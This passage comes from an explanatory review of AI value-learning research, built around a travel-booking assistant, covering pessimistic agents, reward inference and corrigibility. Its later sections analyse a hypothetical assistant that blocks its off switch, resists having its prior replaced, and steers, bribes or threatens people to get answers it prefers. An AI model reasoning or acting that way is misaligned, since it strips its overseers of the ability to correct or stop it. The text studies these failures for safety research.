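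Designers can also check a model by comparing its predictions with what happens. A model that gives an outcome an 80% chance fails any reasonable test if the outcome happens 55% of the time. Carey discusses a similar method in which a machine follows a human's suggestions for a trial period. Afterwards, it acts on its own estimate only if its model predicted her choices accurately, and otherwise it defers to her permanently. His counterexample is a machine that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts every choice correctly during the trial, so it passes the test and then performs the bad action for ever.

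Checks like these can reveal an error but can't rule one out. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) makes this point about statistical tests in general. The hypothesis about 7/12 of the trips passes any test of how often the user picks the faster option. To catch the mistake, someone has to think of testing the choices against emissions, the same idea that was missing from the hypotheses.

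### Models that leave part of the world open

A different approach is to use less specific hypotheses. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) defines an incomplete model as a convex set of probability distributions over everything the learner might observe, where convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member. A complete hypothesis is a set with one member. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) notes that, for a choice between two options, a closed set of this kind is an interval of probabilities, with no prior over the values inside it.

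For the booking assistant, one incomplete model might be that when two trips are similar in price and duration, the user takes the cleaner one with a probability between 0.9 and 1. For every other choice, the interval runs from 0 to 1. This model can be exactly true of her even if nobody could fully describe what she wants.

Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models that meets some technical conditions, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that the world satisfies. The world may satisfy several of them at once. The rest of the world can be arbitrarily complicated, and may even respond to the forecasts. The proof uses a prediction market similar to the one in logical induction, with gamblers who bet on each incomplete model.

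If the forecaster only had to predict the next observation, some of these models would be specialists that make no prediction on certain rounds. But an incomplete model can also make a partial prediction, such as that the next number will be odd, or that each of three outcomes has a probability of at least 0.1.

The theorem guarantees eventual convergence but not how soon it happens, and it doesn't account for the computation the forecasts require. It also covers only models on the list, so if the assistant's list has nothing about emissions, its forecasts need not reflect them.

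### Choosing by the worst case

A learner with an incomplete model needs a rule for choosing actions. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) traces the usual rule to work on imprecise probability. The philosopher Isaac Levi used the term "credal set" for a closed convex set of probability distributions that represents someone's beliefs. The learner picks the action with the highest worst-case expected utility across the set. Natural axioms about preferences imply this rule, much as other axioms imply maximising expected utility.

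Suppose the user is in a hurry on some trips and short of money on the rest. The assistant knows that the chance of a hurry is between 0.55 and 0.95, and that it may change from trip to trip. The assistant books the train because its worst-case expected utility is 7, compared with 5.5 for the flight and 0.5 for the coach. If it had used the midpoint of 0.75 as the probability, it would have booked the flight, which would have had an expected utility of 7.5.

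Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove guarantees for learners of this kind. A model gives each action a credal set of possible observations, and the environment may pick any distribution from the set on each round, even with the aim of doing harm. The learner doesn't know which models are true. Its regret against a true model M over T rounds is the gap between

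T · max_a min_{μ ∈ M(a)} E_μ[reward]

and the total reward it can expect in the worst environment consistent with M. In one family of problems, called robust linear bandits, they show that regret grows roughly as the square root of T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

This is a modest standard. If the user is in a hurry 95% of the time, the flight is worth 9.5 and the train still 7. The assistant could always book the train, get 2.5 less than the flight on every trip, and have no regret, because the best guaranteed value under its model is 7. It would have to do better only if its list also contained a narrower true model. For example, if a true model on the list put the chance of a hurry between 0.9 and 1, the standard would rise to 9, and the assistant would have to learn to book flights.

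Appel and Kosoy require at least one model on the list to be true, which is a much easier condition to satisfy than requiring a complete true hypothesis. They also assume a known reward function, so the learner can calculate its reward from its action and observation. This is a serious limitation here because a value learner isn't given a way to score outcomes for the user. The algorithms are also computationally inefficient.

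Infra-Bayesianism extends credal sets with a new rule for updating. Bayes' rule discards futures that an observation rules out, whereas the infra-Bayesian rule keeps a record of the value they would have had, so that later decisions agree with the plan the learner would have made at the start. When each hypothesis contains a single distribution, the infra-Bayesian rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent built on this theory. In the paper's main test of learning, the agent chooses repeatedly between two levers, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world the better lever also occasionally gives a penalty of 1,000. A Bayesian agent starts with a definite prior over the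 two worlds, while the infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky and prepares for the worse case.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
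| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agent with the bad prior does badly because it usually learns that its prior is wrong only when the catastrophe happens. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent loses a lot by being cautious. Its median regret is about 100 times the Bayesian agent's, which is the total loss from pulling the worse lever 99 times at 0.4 per pull.

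These results concern a bad prior more than a missing hypothesis. Both agents had the risky world among their hypotheses, but the Bayesian one gave it too little weight. Without that hypothesis, the infra-Bayesian agent would have had no reason to avoid the trap. Aryal and colleagues present the agent as a proof of concept, limited to small sets of hypotheses and to problems without lasting states.

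### When the user has no ranking to learn

The missing hypothesis may also be that the user's preferences are incomplete. Earlier, she had to choose between visiting her father and joining her friends' expedition, and preferred neither to the other. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers what a machine learns when someone in this position has to answer anyway. Developers often train reward models on forced choices like this, where people have no option to say that they can't compare the two outputs.

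If the assistant asks her repeatedly which trip she prefers, she may say the visit on Monday and the expedition on Thursday. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a machine that assumes complete preferences will interpret such reversals as limited rationality. In the off-switch game, a machine has less reason to defer to a person it considers unreliable. If the assistant concludes from her answers that she picks the wrong trip half the time, asking her is no better than tossing a coin, so it makes the choice itself, even though her values leave that choice open.

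They conclude that a machine needs to represent both incomplete preferences and its own uncertainty about them. In their model, a machine that supervises itself using only point estimates has too little reason to defer to a person of limited rationality, so it must keep track of how unsure it is. If it also allows for incomparable options, it no longer has to treat a reversal as a mistake. The assistant can't work out which trip to book from a gap in her preferences, but the gap is a good reason to let her decide.

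Benavoli and colleagues also propose lexicographic utilities, which rank outcomes by one consideration first and use the next only to break ties. An order to shut down could then take priority over any amount of success at a task. Ordinary utilities can't express this, because a large enough gain on the task would outweigh the order.

### Acting on the most cautious plausible theory

Other researchers keep Bayesian weights for deciding which theories to take seriously, and then act on the worst of those. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that works as follows:

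1. It keeps a posterior over a countable list of world models, each of which predicts observations and rewards.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until together they hold more than a share β of the posterior.
3. It finds the plan whose worst expected reward under those models is highest.
4. It sometimes lets a human mentor act instead, more often when the mentor might do much better than the plan. If every plan has a worst-case value of zero, it always defers.

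Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance of asking the mentor falls to zero. Their safety result concerns an event E that has never happened, such as a trip that leaves the user stranded overnight. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own choice is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the prior on the true world model, and c is the relative prior of a twin model that matches the true one until E happens and predicts zero reward from then on. Until E happens, observations can't distinguish the two, so a pessimistic enough agent keeps the twin among the models it considers and avoids E. The designers don't have to describe E or even know about it. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, keeping the risk below 5% requires a β of at least 0.99995.

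The result assumes that the true world model is on the list, along with twins for the events that matter, and that the agent observes real rewards. Cohen and Hutter make the first assumption easier to accept by allowing a list of all computable models, but the agent is then impossible to run. The guarantee also covers only events without a precedent, so this kind of pessimism protects against new harms better than against familiar ones that nobody has recognised. The booking assistant has already booked dozens of flights, so the guarantee does not cover another booking.

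Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use a similar idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* to check the actions that another system proposes. They compare it to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the committee rejects any action that even one member considers too dangerous, it is at least as careful as the member who is right.

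Bengio and colleagues ignore theories with too little support. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior on the true theory, the true theory remains plausible at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. While it does, the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory is an upper limit on the true probability. With a prior of 0.01 on the true theory and a δ of 0.05, α has to be below 0.0005, so the checker must include some very improbable theories.

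The test was a game with ten levers, in which a reward above a certain threshold causes an explosion. The rewards depend on a hidden string of ten binary digits, so there are 1,024 possibilities, all equally likely at the start. For the guarantee to hold with 95% confidence, α must be below about 0.00005. With a small α, the checker rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the checker rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the checker performed about as well as a simpler one that averages the theories' estimates of harm. The experiment gives little reason to think that the checker can provide the guarantee without rejecting most actions.

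This guarantee also depends on a positive prior for the true theory. Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the closest theories instead. For the booking assistant, the closest theory is "fast", which predicts no harm from flying. A bound on the harm it predicts therefore does not limit the harm the user cares about.

### Whether any model covers emissions

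The same problem limits a collection of partial models. If the assistant's only specialists are "fast" and "cheap" and both are awake for every choice, the specialist algorithm gives them the same million-to-one weights as Bayes' rule. Choosing by the worst case doesn't help either. The budget flight's score of 8 under both hypotheses beats the train's 7, so even the most cautious assistant books the flight when it's available.

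Suppose the designers add a model that gives 90% to the cleaner option. Even with a starting weight of 1/110, it overtakes "fast" within about ten choices if they come in the usual proportions. A Bayesian who added the same forecast as a hypothesis with a prior of 1/110 would learn just as quickly. So the improvement comes from the designers having thought of emissions, and the algorithm for combining the models makes little difference.

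Partial models make it easier to include the thought that some travellers mind emissions, because the designer doesn't have to decide what those travellers think about price, comfort or arriving late. A Bayesian who wants a complete hypothesis has to settle all of these, or leave them open in a way that comes close to using a partial model. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem finding bounds that need only partial explanations, similar to the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong before they do something dangerous. The possibility that its user minds the emissions would be enough to make the booking assistant ask her before booking the next flight.

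## What counts as evidence about values

When the booking assistant's user picks a flight, the odds on "fast" rise by a factor of four, but only because the designers assumed that she usually picks the trip that suits her. Her bookings can't confirm this assumption, since the assistant needs it to learn anything from them. A Bayesian learner and a collection of partial models both score their hypotheses against what a person does, so both need an assumption about how behaviour relates to values.

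### Three explanations of the same bookings

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) divides any explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. An explanation fits if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy, a full description of what they would do in every situation.

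Suppose the user takes the flight whenever she can choose between a flight, a train and a coach. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Flight | Train | Coach | How she chooses | Best trip for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 10 | 7 | 0 | Takes the highest value | Flight |
| Anti-rational | −10 | −7 | 0 | Takes the lowest value | Coach |
| No stable preferences | 0 | 0 | 0 | Always takes the flight, whatever the values | Any of them |

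Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the problem remains even when the observer knows π perfectly, as Mindermann and Armstrong assume. Some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling all her rewards doesn't change which trip is best for her, and an observer who sees a perfectly rational person in enough different environments can rule out many wrong reward functions. But if the observer reverses both the rewards and the planner, the new explanation predicts the same behaviour in every environment.

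Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the rational explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Running any explanation that fits will produce the person's policy, π, so no such explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. A few extra lines turn that program into an explanation with no preferences ("do π, whatever the rewards") or into one with a perfectly rational person who earns a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. Both are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing the signs also takes very little code, so the anti-rational version of any explanation is about as simple as the original.

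The explanation most people would accept is probably longer, because it has to describe how the person falls short of her own values. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to include how strong it is in a given person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Mindermann and Armstrong present this part of the argument as a conjecture. They also note that program length depends on the programming language, and that someone could design a language in which the right explanation was a single character.

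Suppose a Bayesian assistant starts with a 10% probability that the user chooses badly, meaning that 80% of the time she picks the option that suits her less. "Wants cheap and chooses badly" then predicts the same bookings as "wants fast and chooses well", so the probability that she wants fast flights never rises above 90%, however many she takes. If the assistant starts with a 50% probability that she chooses badly, the probability that she wants fast flights stays at 50%.

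Inferring values from behaviour requires what Mindermann and Armstrong call a normative assumption, which is an assumption about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. We can't get it from observation alone. People often agree about when someone else is making a mistake, so they must share some of these assumptions. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a small set of them, with enough data, will be enough to infer the rest.

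### What a prediction market can settle

Collections of partial models have the same difficulty. If one specialist assumes the user wants fast trips and chooses well, and another assumes she wants cheap trips and chooses badly, they make identical forecasts. The specialist algorithm therefore never changes the ratio of their weights. Traders in a logical inductor who bet on her bookings would also earn the same amount with either theory.

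A market can even favour the less useful model. Suppose the user keeps booking 6 a.m. flights and sleeping through them. One specialist contains no information about her values and gives a probability of 0.9 that she will book the 6 a.m. flight again. Another includes the fact that she would be better off leaving at nine, but it predicts that she will learn from her mistakes, so it gives 0.6. Each time she books the early flight, the first specialist gains on the second by a factor of 1.5, which compounds to about 58 after ten bookings. Its forecasts justify that gain, but an assistant that followed it would keep booking flights she misses.

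Ngo concedes that values, unlike predictions, have no ground-truth signal, so prediction markets don't help when models disagree about what is good. He would have the models vote on values instead. A vote can determine what the system does, but it isn't evidence that the winning models are right.

Armstrong doubts that questions about human values always have a right answer. In *Learning values, or defining them?*, he compares two other questions. One is whether a teapot is orbiting the Sun between Earth and Mars, which has an answer even if nobody ever finds it. The other is who really won the 1986 World Cup match between Argentina and England, in which Diego Maradona scored with his hand and the referee allowed the goal. The answer depends on whether "won" means the official result or a result within the rules, and more facts about the match wouldn't settle that.

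If values are like the football match, a procedure for learning them defines them. When the procedure has a flaw, designers who believe in a hidden true reward will try to make it converge on that reward. Armstrong would rather they asked whether the procedure is a good definition, for example whether they want to count flights that the user books and then sleeps through. He thinks this is the better question even if true values exist, because nobody has defined them well enough to show that a procedure is getting closer to them.

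### Felt reward

David Lorell and John Wentworth, who defended the Bayesian framework against Ngo, think instead that people learn about their own values from the reward signals in their brains, such as pleasure and disgust. Someone who says "I thought I wanted that job, but it was pretty dull" is correcting a belief in light of new evidence.

Wentworth and Lorell's essay *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024) explains what beliefs about values refer to. People can learn facts about Harry Potter, and be wrong about him, because the books and films depict him consistently. In the same way, a person has real values to the extent that a consistent set of values provides a short description of her reward signals. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this is an empirical claim, since sceptics about values would be right if reward signals had no such description.

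The same test distinguishes a change in someone's values from a change in her beliefs about them. Pregnancy can alter a person's reward signals for years. If two sets of values then describe those signals better than one, her values have changed. Someone else may think she wants power until she finds out how much she dislikes hurting people to get it. If she would have felt the same at any earlier time, only her beliefs about her values have changed.

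The test also allows for misleading signals. If half a television screen turns blue, viewers blame the television. Wentworth and Lorell think a drug rush should be treated the same way, because people know that drugs interfere with reward signals. If the user feels wonderful on a flight, she might conclude that she loves flying. Once she remembers that she drank three glasses of champagne, the feeling is no longer evidence either way, just as her first two flights were no evidence that she wanted speed once the assistant knew that her employer had paid.

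Commenters on the essay raise harder cases. One points out that some people who take a drug call it awesome and want more, without thinking anything has interfered with their values. Another describes a child who comes to enjoy dutiful work because the children around her do, but who might have grown up to enjoy puzzles if her parents had been different. Either upbringing could produce consistent signals, so Wentworth and Lorell's test seems to count whichever she ends up enjoying as part of her real values.

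A version of Mindermann and Armstrong's problem also arises here. All the signals fit a description in which a person values whatever gives her a reward signal, including drugs. To reject that description, she needs to know how signals go wrong. She can learn this about drugs from physiology and from other people, but nobody has comparable knowledge of which influences in an upbringing distort a person's values and which form them.

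de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, treats reward signals as evidence of a hidden quantity he calls basic value, which the mind represents and tries to maximise. He compares this to vision, in which signals from the retina are evidence of how far away an object is. Basic value plays the role of the hidden parameter θ in an assistance game, except that the person doesn't know it either.

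He gives conditions under which she will learn it. Her beliefs converge on the truth if her model is well specified and her signals aren't systematically misleading. A simpler learner that doesn't use Bayes' rule can also succeed. When it moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives a signal r, it changes its estimate V(s) by

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

In simple settings this converges too, if the signals are correct on average. It fails if a person's basic value is healthy eating but her signals track sugar. Her first doughnut might give r = 1 and raise the estimated value of doughnuts from 0 to 1, and further doughnuts would keep it there. She can still lower the estimate after reading on the packet that a doughnut contains 600 calories, but this correction comes from reasoning rather than the signal.

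On de Font-Reaulx's view, then, someone's reward signals can mislead her about sugar for her whole life. On Wentworth and Lorell's view, such a consistent craving might be one of her values. The booking assistant can't use either theory directly because it receives the user's ratings and remarks, not her reward signals. Its designers also have to assume something about how those ratings and remarks reflect what she feels.

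### What the evaluator believed

A rating is misleading when the rater has misunderstood what she is rating. In one early experiment, developers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such feedback as a judgement of what the evaluators believed they saw. Their approval is then evidence that grasping the ball is good, not that hovering in front of it is.

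In their model, people care about a list of features. If R_f is how much someone likes feature f, then

true value = Σ λ_f · R_f

rating = Σ ε_f · R_f

where λ_f is how strongly the feature is really present and ε_f is how strongly she believes it is. The booking assistant might use three features: speed, savings and emissions. In the table below, the user notices emissions only when the booking page displays them.

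| Trip | Speed | Savings | Emissions she believes in | Her rating | Real emissions | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long flight | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Coach | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Short flight, emissions displayed | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

From the first two ratings, the assistant can work out that a unit of speed is worth 2 to her and a unit of savings 1. The short flight would then score 4 for its speed, but she gave it 1, so a unit of emissions must be worth −3. The assistant can now correct her rating of the long flight from 6 to 0, which puts it below the coach. Without the third rating, any value for emissions would fit, including a large positive one.

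Lang and Forré prove that the assistant can recover the true value of every possible trip from her ratings exactly when any change in the feature weights that alters some trip's true value also changes at least one of her ratings. They call a belief model with this property complete. If the weights could be anything, the condition is that the real features of every possible trip are a weighted sum of the features she believed the rated trips had. Her beliefs about each trip don't have to be accurate.

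In one example, a person evaluates computer code. Only one of the programs she sees contains a security vulnerability, and she misses it, so a reward function that favours vulnerabilities fits all her feedback. Adding one program whose vulnerability she notices is enough to fix this, even though she still misjudges the other one. Background knowledge can also take the place of an extra rating. In another example, the aim is to write stories for a child. If we know that she dislikes moral lessons exactly as much as she likes scary scenes, she has to rate one fewer story.

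The method assumes the designers know which features matter, how strongly each is present and what the evaluator believed. It also assumes that she rates trips by adding up what she believes about them. This second assumption is the normative one that rules out a person with the opposite values who rates everything backwards. Lang and Forré accept that designers won't know anyone's beliefs exactly. They show that a different belief model can replace the true one if it is complete and can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but leave testing this to later work.

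### Faulty memory

People's beliefs can also be wrong because they forget. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models users who act sensibly on a memory that decays. The simulated user has to look at an object in a side room, then walk along a corridor to the matching object at one of its two ends. At every step, the user forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability θ.

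With θ at 0, the user looks once and walks to the right place. At 0.4, she looks for longer before walking. At 0.7, she sometimes turns round to check again, and at 1 she guesses without looking. An observer who assumed she had a perfect memory might conclude from the extra looks that she likes looking at the object.

Zhu and colleagues infer θ from her movements. Their algorithm keeps many guesses about θ and, for each of these, many guesses about what she remembers. After each action, it gives more weight to the guesses under which that action was likely. Across 11 values of θ, the average error was 0.009 after 100 steps, and it had already fallen by 90% by step 45. In another test, an AI assistant trained on these estimates learned to leave users with good memories alone, remind moderately forgetful users of what they had seen, and tell the most forgetful users where to go.

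The researchers gave the algorithm the user's goal, the rules of the environment and the type of memory fault. The simulated users also followed the same model that the algorithm used to interpret them. So the experiment shows that an observer who knows what a person wants can learn how that person makes mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning usually does the opposite, assuming how a person chooses and inferring what they want. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that behaviour alone can't reveal both.

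A designer could have the assistant first measure the user's forgetfulness in a task with an obvious goal, such as finding a booking reference she needs, and then allow for it when inferring which trips she likes. This would require the normative assumption that she errs in the same way in both tasks. That seems much safer than assuming she never errs, but it could fail if she pays more attention when choosing a holiday.

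### Values that serve other values

Most outcomes that matter to people never come up in their choices. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that many values are means to deeper ones, so a system that knows some of a person's values and beliefs can infer others. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health.

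His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and the sum covers the further outcomes x that o might affect. In its simple form, the impact on x is the difference x makes to the person multiplied by how much more likely she thinks o makes it:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] · [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

Suppose the user's real aim is to be home for dinner, which is worth 10 to her, and missing it is worth 0. She thinks her chance of getting home in time is 0.9 with the flight and 0.2 without it, so the flight is worth 10 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 7. If a new high-speed train gives her a chance of 0.8, the assistant can value it at 6 before she has taken it. If her family cancels the dinner, the flight loses its value immediately.

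An ordinary utility function could assign 7 to the flight, but it wouldn't record the reason. de Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. A system using inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself, and would then have no basis for predicting what else she might do to avoid the flu. Recording the reasons would also help with the emissions problem. If the assistant knows that its user cares about the climate and believes that flying harms it, it can predict that she will like cleaner trips before she has chosen one, though its designers still have to include the climate in the model.

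The method assumes that people's values fit their deeper aims and their beliefs. De Font-Reaulx cites a large body of neuroscience in support, but the 6 a.m. flights suggest that the fit is imperfect. It is also harder to infer ends from means than the reverse. For example, Miriam might be getting vaccinated to protect her grandmother or to satisfy her employer, and the vaccination alone doesn't show which.

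He leaves open what a system should do about values that rest on false beliefs, such as those of a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless and would otherwise stop. The two formulas give different answers if the user wants the cleanest trip and wrongly believes that the flight pollutes less than the train. The flight scores higher under de Font-Reaulx's formula, which uses her own probabilities, but the train scores higher under Lang and Forré's true value, which depends on the emissions each trip really causes. The designers can't tell from her bookings and ratings which formula to use, but the assistant could show her the emissions figures and let her choose again.

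## Whether the learner goes on accepting correction

A user can correct the assistant by choosing again only if it still accepts her correction after it has learned a lot about her. In the off-switch game, a machine that is unsure what someone values has a reason to let her stop it. Critics argue that this reason disappears as the machine learns what she values, and that a machine that learns from people's answers may also try to influence those answers.

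### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised the first problem. In an example from Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, a machine assigns a probability of one third to each of three candidate utility functions. No outcome does well under all three. The machine believes that people know which one is right and would pursue it reasonably well without its help.

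Suppose the booking assistant considers "fast", "cheap" and "clean" equally likely, and starts by booking flights for the coming year. The user reaches for the off switch. The assistant concludes that "fast" is wrong, which leaves "cheap" and "clean" equally likely. Its options might then have the following illustrative values.

| Option | If she wants cheap | If she wants clean | Expected utility |
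|---|---|---|---|
| Keep booking fast trips | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Book cheap trips | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Book clean trips | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Book compromises | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Shut down and let her book | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Block the switch, find out which she wants, then book | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the assistant had only the first five options, it would shut down because she knows what to look for, even though it is better at finding trips. This holds only if the compromise is fairly poor. If the compromise were worth 8 under both hypotheses, the assistant would book it and carry on.

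The sixth option removes the advantage of shutting down. The assistant can learn what she wants by watching her, and then it has both her knowledge and its own skill. It can prefer this option before it has finished learning, because it foresees that it will learn, so it has a reason to block the switch today. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent machine with uncertain values will accept or resist correction just as it would if its values were already fixed at the ones it would reach after seeing all the evidence.

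Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People tell it to shut down, because otherwise it will never be sure it has the colour right. It asks them their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and goes back to making paperclips.

Designers might try to preserve deference by making the machine believe that it can't learn any more from watching people. But the machine was willing to shut down only because it expected people's actions to fit the true utility function, and if they do, watching them is informative. The user might book the same slow train whether she wanted cheap trips or clean ones. Her choice would then reveal nothing about which she wanted, but the assistant could book that train itself, or find one that is both cheaper and cleaner.

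### Whether the example proves too much

In the table, the user gets 9 if the assistant blocks the switch and 7 if it doesn't. Defenders of assistance games therefore reply that blocking the switch is good for her if one of the assistant's hypotheses is true. If none is true, the problem is misspecification, which would damage any value learner. Stuart Russell, who helped develop assistance games, similarly argues in his exchange with Yudkowsky in Astral Codex Ten that a machine can become certain of a terrible utility function only if its prior assigned every better one zero probability.

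Suppose the user reached for the switch because she wants to travel less. None of the three hypotheses allows for this. Every trip the assistant books is worth nothing to her, but the assistant still expects a value of 9 from blocking the switch.

People who want machines to defer answer that this is the case they were worried about. They doubt that anyone can write a prior that leads to the right values even with unlimited data, and they hoped that an off switch would protect them from a wrong one. Designers with a prior they could trust wouldn't need the switch. Making the machine more capable doesn't help, because although it will make fewer mistakes about facts, its prior partly determines what it counts as a mistake about values. It also has a reason to stop its designers from replacing the prior, since a new prior would lead it to different conclusions.

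So the reply is right about the cause of the failure, but it doesn't restore the protection. Russell and Yudkowsky still disagree about how bad the failure would be. Russell suggests that a machine might settle on a slightly wrong utility function and still give people 99.9% of what the right one would, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone. Yudkowsky thinks that every learning rule anyone can currently state would end up so far from human values that maximising the result would destroy everything people care about. Neither gives evidence about the size of the error. The earlier examples of misspecification support Yudkowsky's view that hypotheses will be missing, but a missing hypothesis about emissions wouldn't necessarily cause a catastrophe.

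Russell also argues that "keep observing" is an action, so unless the machine is sure that observing is harmless, it should say that it plans to continue and let people decide. Yudkowsky replies that a machine stops looking for evidence when more evidence isn't worth gathering, which may be long before it is certain. The dispute again depends on what the prior contains, because Russell's argument works if the prior includes hypotheses in which continued observation would be harmful. In the travel example it doesn't, so the assistant can't interpret the user's objection as a sign that she wants to be left alone.

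Some researchers are more optimistic because a machine may take a long time to use up the evidence. If research on human judgement keeps pace with AI, designers could keep giving machines better priors, and uncertainty would serve as a stopgap. That seems plausible for the booking assistant, which its designers can replace every year, but it is less reassuring for a machine that can foresee and prevent its replacement.

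According to Arbital, a lasting solution might require the machine to believe that its own reasoning about values will go wrong, even after it has taken this belief into account, and that people will do better. Ordinary updating tends to undermine such a belief, because an agent that learns of a flaw in its reasoning corrects for it and then trusts the result. The article compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose. Some decision theories can represent that situation, but it isn't clear that any of them would help to design a machine that accepts shutdown.

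### Asking the question with the easiest answer

A machine that accepts correction can still influence what the correction will be. Suppose the booking assistant's learning rule takes the user's next answer as final evidence of what she wants. The assistant can ask "Would you like to save money?" or "Would you like to get there sooner?", and it expects a yes to either. Its expected score is 9 if it learns that she wants cheap trips, which are easy to find, but only 4 if it learns that she wants fast ones, which sell out. If it chooses the question with the higher expected score, it asks about money.

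Armstrong calls this motivated value selection. He lists other ways for an agent to get the answers it favours. It could choose whom to ask, wait until people are tired, use ambiguous words, or offer examples that it can generalise to suit itself. In extreme cases it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the channel and send itself the answers.

His remedy is a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. Let P(u) be the agent's current probability that u is the correct utility function, and let P(u | a) be its probability after taking action a and seeing what follows. Then for every u and every a,

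E[P(u | a)] = P(u)

In the example, the assistant starts at 0.5 for "cheap". It expects to end at 1 if it asks about money and at 0 if it asks about speed, so its rule violates the condition. Correct Bayesian updating would satisfy the condition because it gives no weight to an answer the user would have given whatever she wanted.

The condition also removes the opposite fault, in which an agent avoids learning. Armstrong illustrates this with an agent that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and thinks cakes and deaths are equally likely to be what is good. If it doesn't ask which is good, it causes three deaths, for an expected utility of 1.5. If it has no idea what the answer would be, asking is worth 2, the average of 1 for the cake and 3 for the deaths, so it asks. But if it already knows the answer would be "cake", asking is worth only 1, so it prefers not to ask. An agent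 that satisfies the condition can't make this mistake, because if it can predict the answer, it must already believe it.

Even an agent that can't predict the answer may avoid asking if its formula contains a small error. If the agent scores its later, better-informed actions by the beliefs it holds now, instead of the beliefs it will hold then, the value of asking falls from 2 to 1, so it doesn't ask.

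The condition still leaves a gap. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which of the two is easy. It will find out before it acts, so without asking about values it expects 1.5. Someone reliable is about to tell it that the right option is the hard one. This doesn't change the probability of either utility function, which stays at 0.5, so the condition holds. But once the agent has heard it, the agent will make only one item, worth 1, so it would rather not hear it. Armstrong closes the gap by requiring the same balance given any fact h:

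E[P(u | h, a)] = P(u | h)

For example, if cake turns out to be hard, the agent must already believe that cake is right in that case, whether or not it listens. It then gains nothing by avoiding the message. Armstrong acknowledges that he doesn't know how to build an agent that meets this stronger condition, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

### Paying an agent not to mind

Armstrong's alternative is to let the agent change its utility function and compensate it for the change. If the agent switches from utility function u to v, it then scores outcomes by

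v − E(v, if it switches) + E(u, if it doesn't)

Suppose the assistant expects a utility of 10 from booking fast trips and 6 from booking cheap ones. When the designers switch it from "fast" to "cheap", it gets a bonus of 4, so it still expects a total of 10. If it had first found a way to get 9 from cheap trips, the bonus would be only 1. It therefore gains nothing by preventing the switch, causing it, or influencing which utility function comes next.

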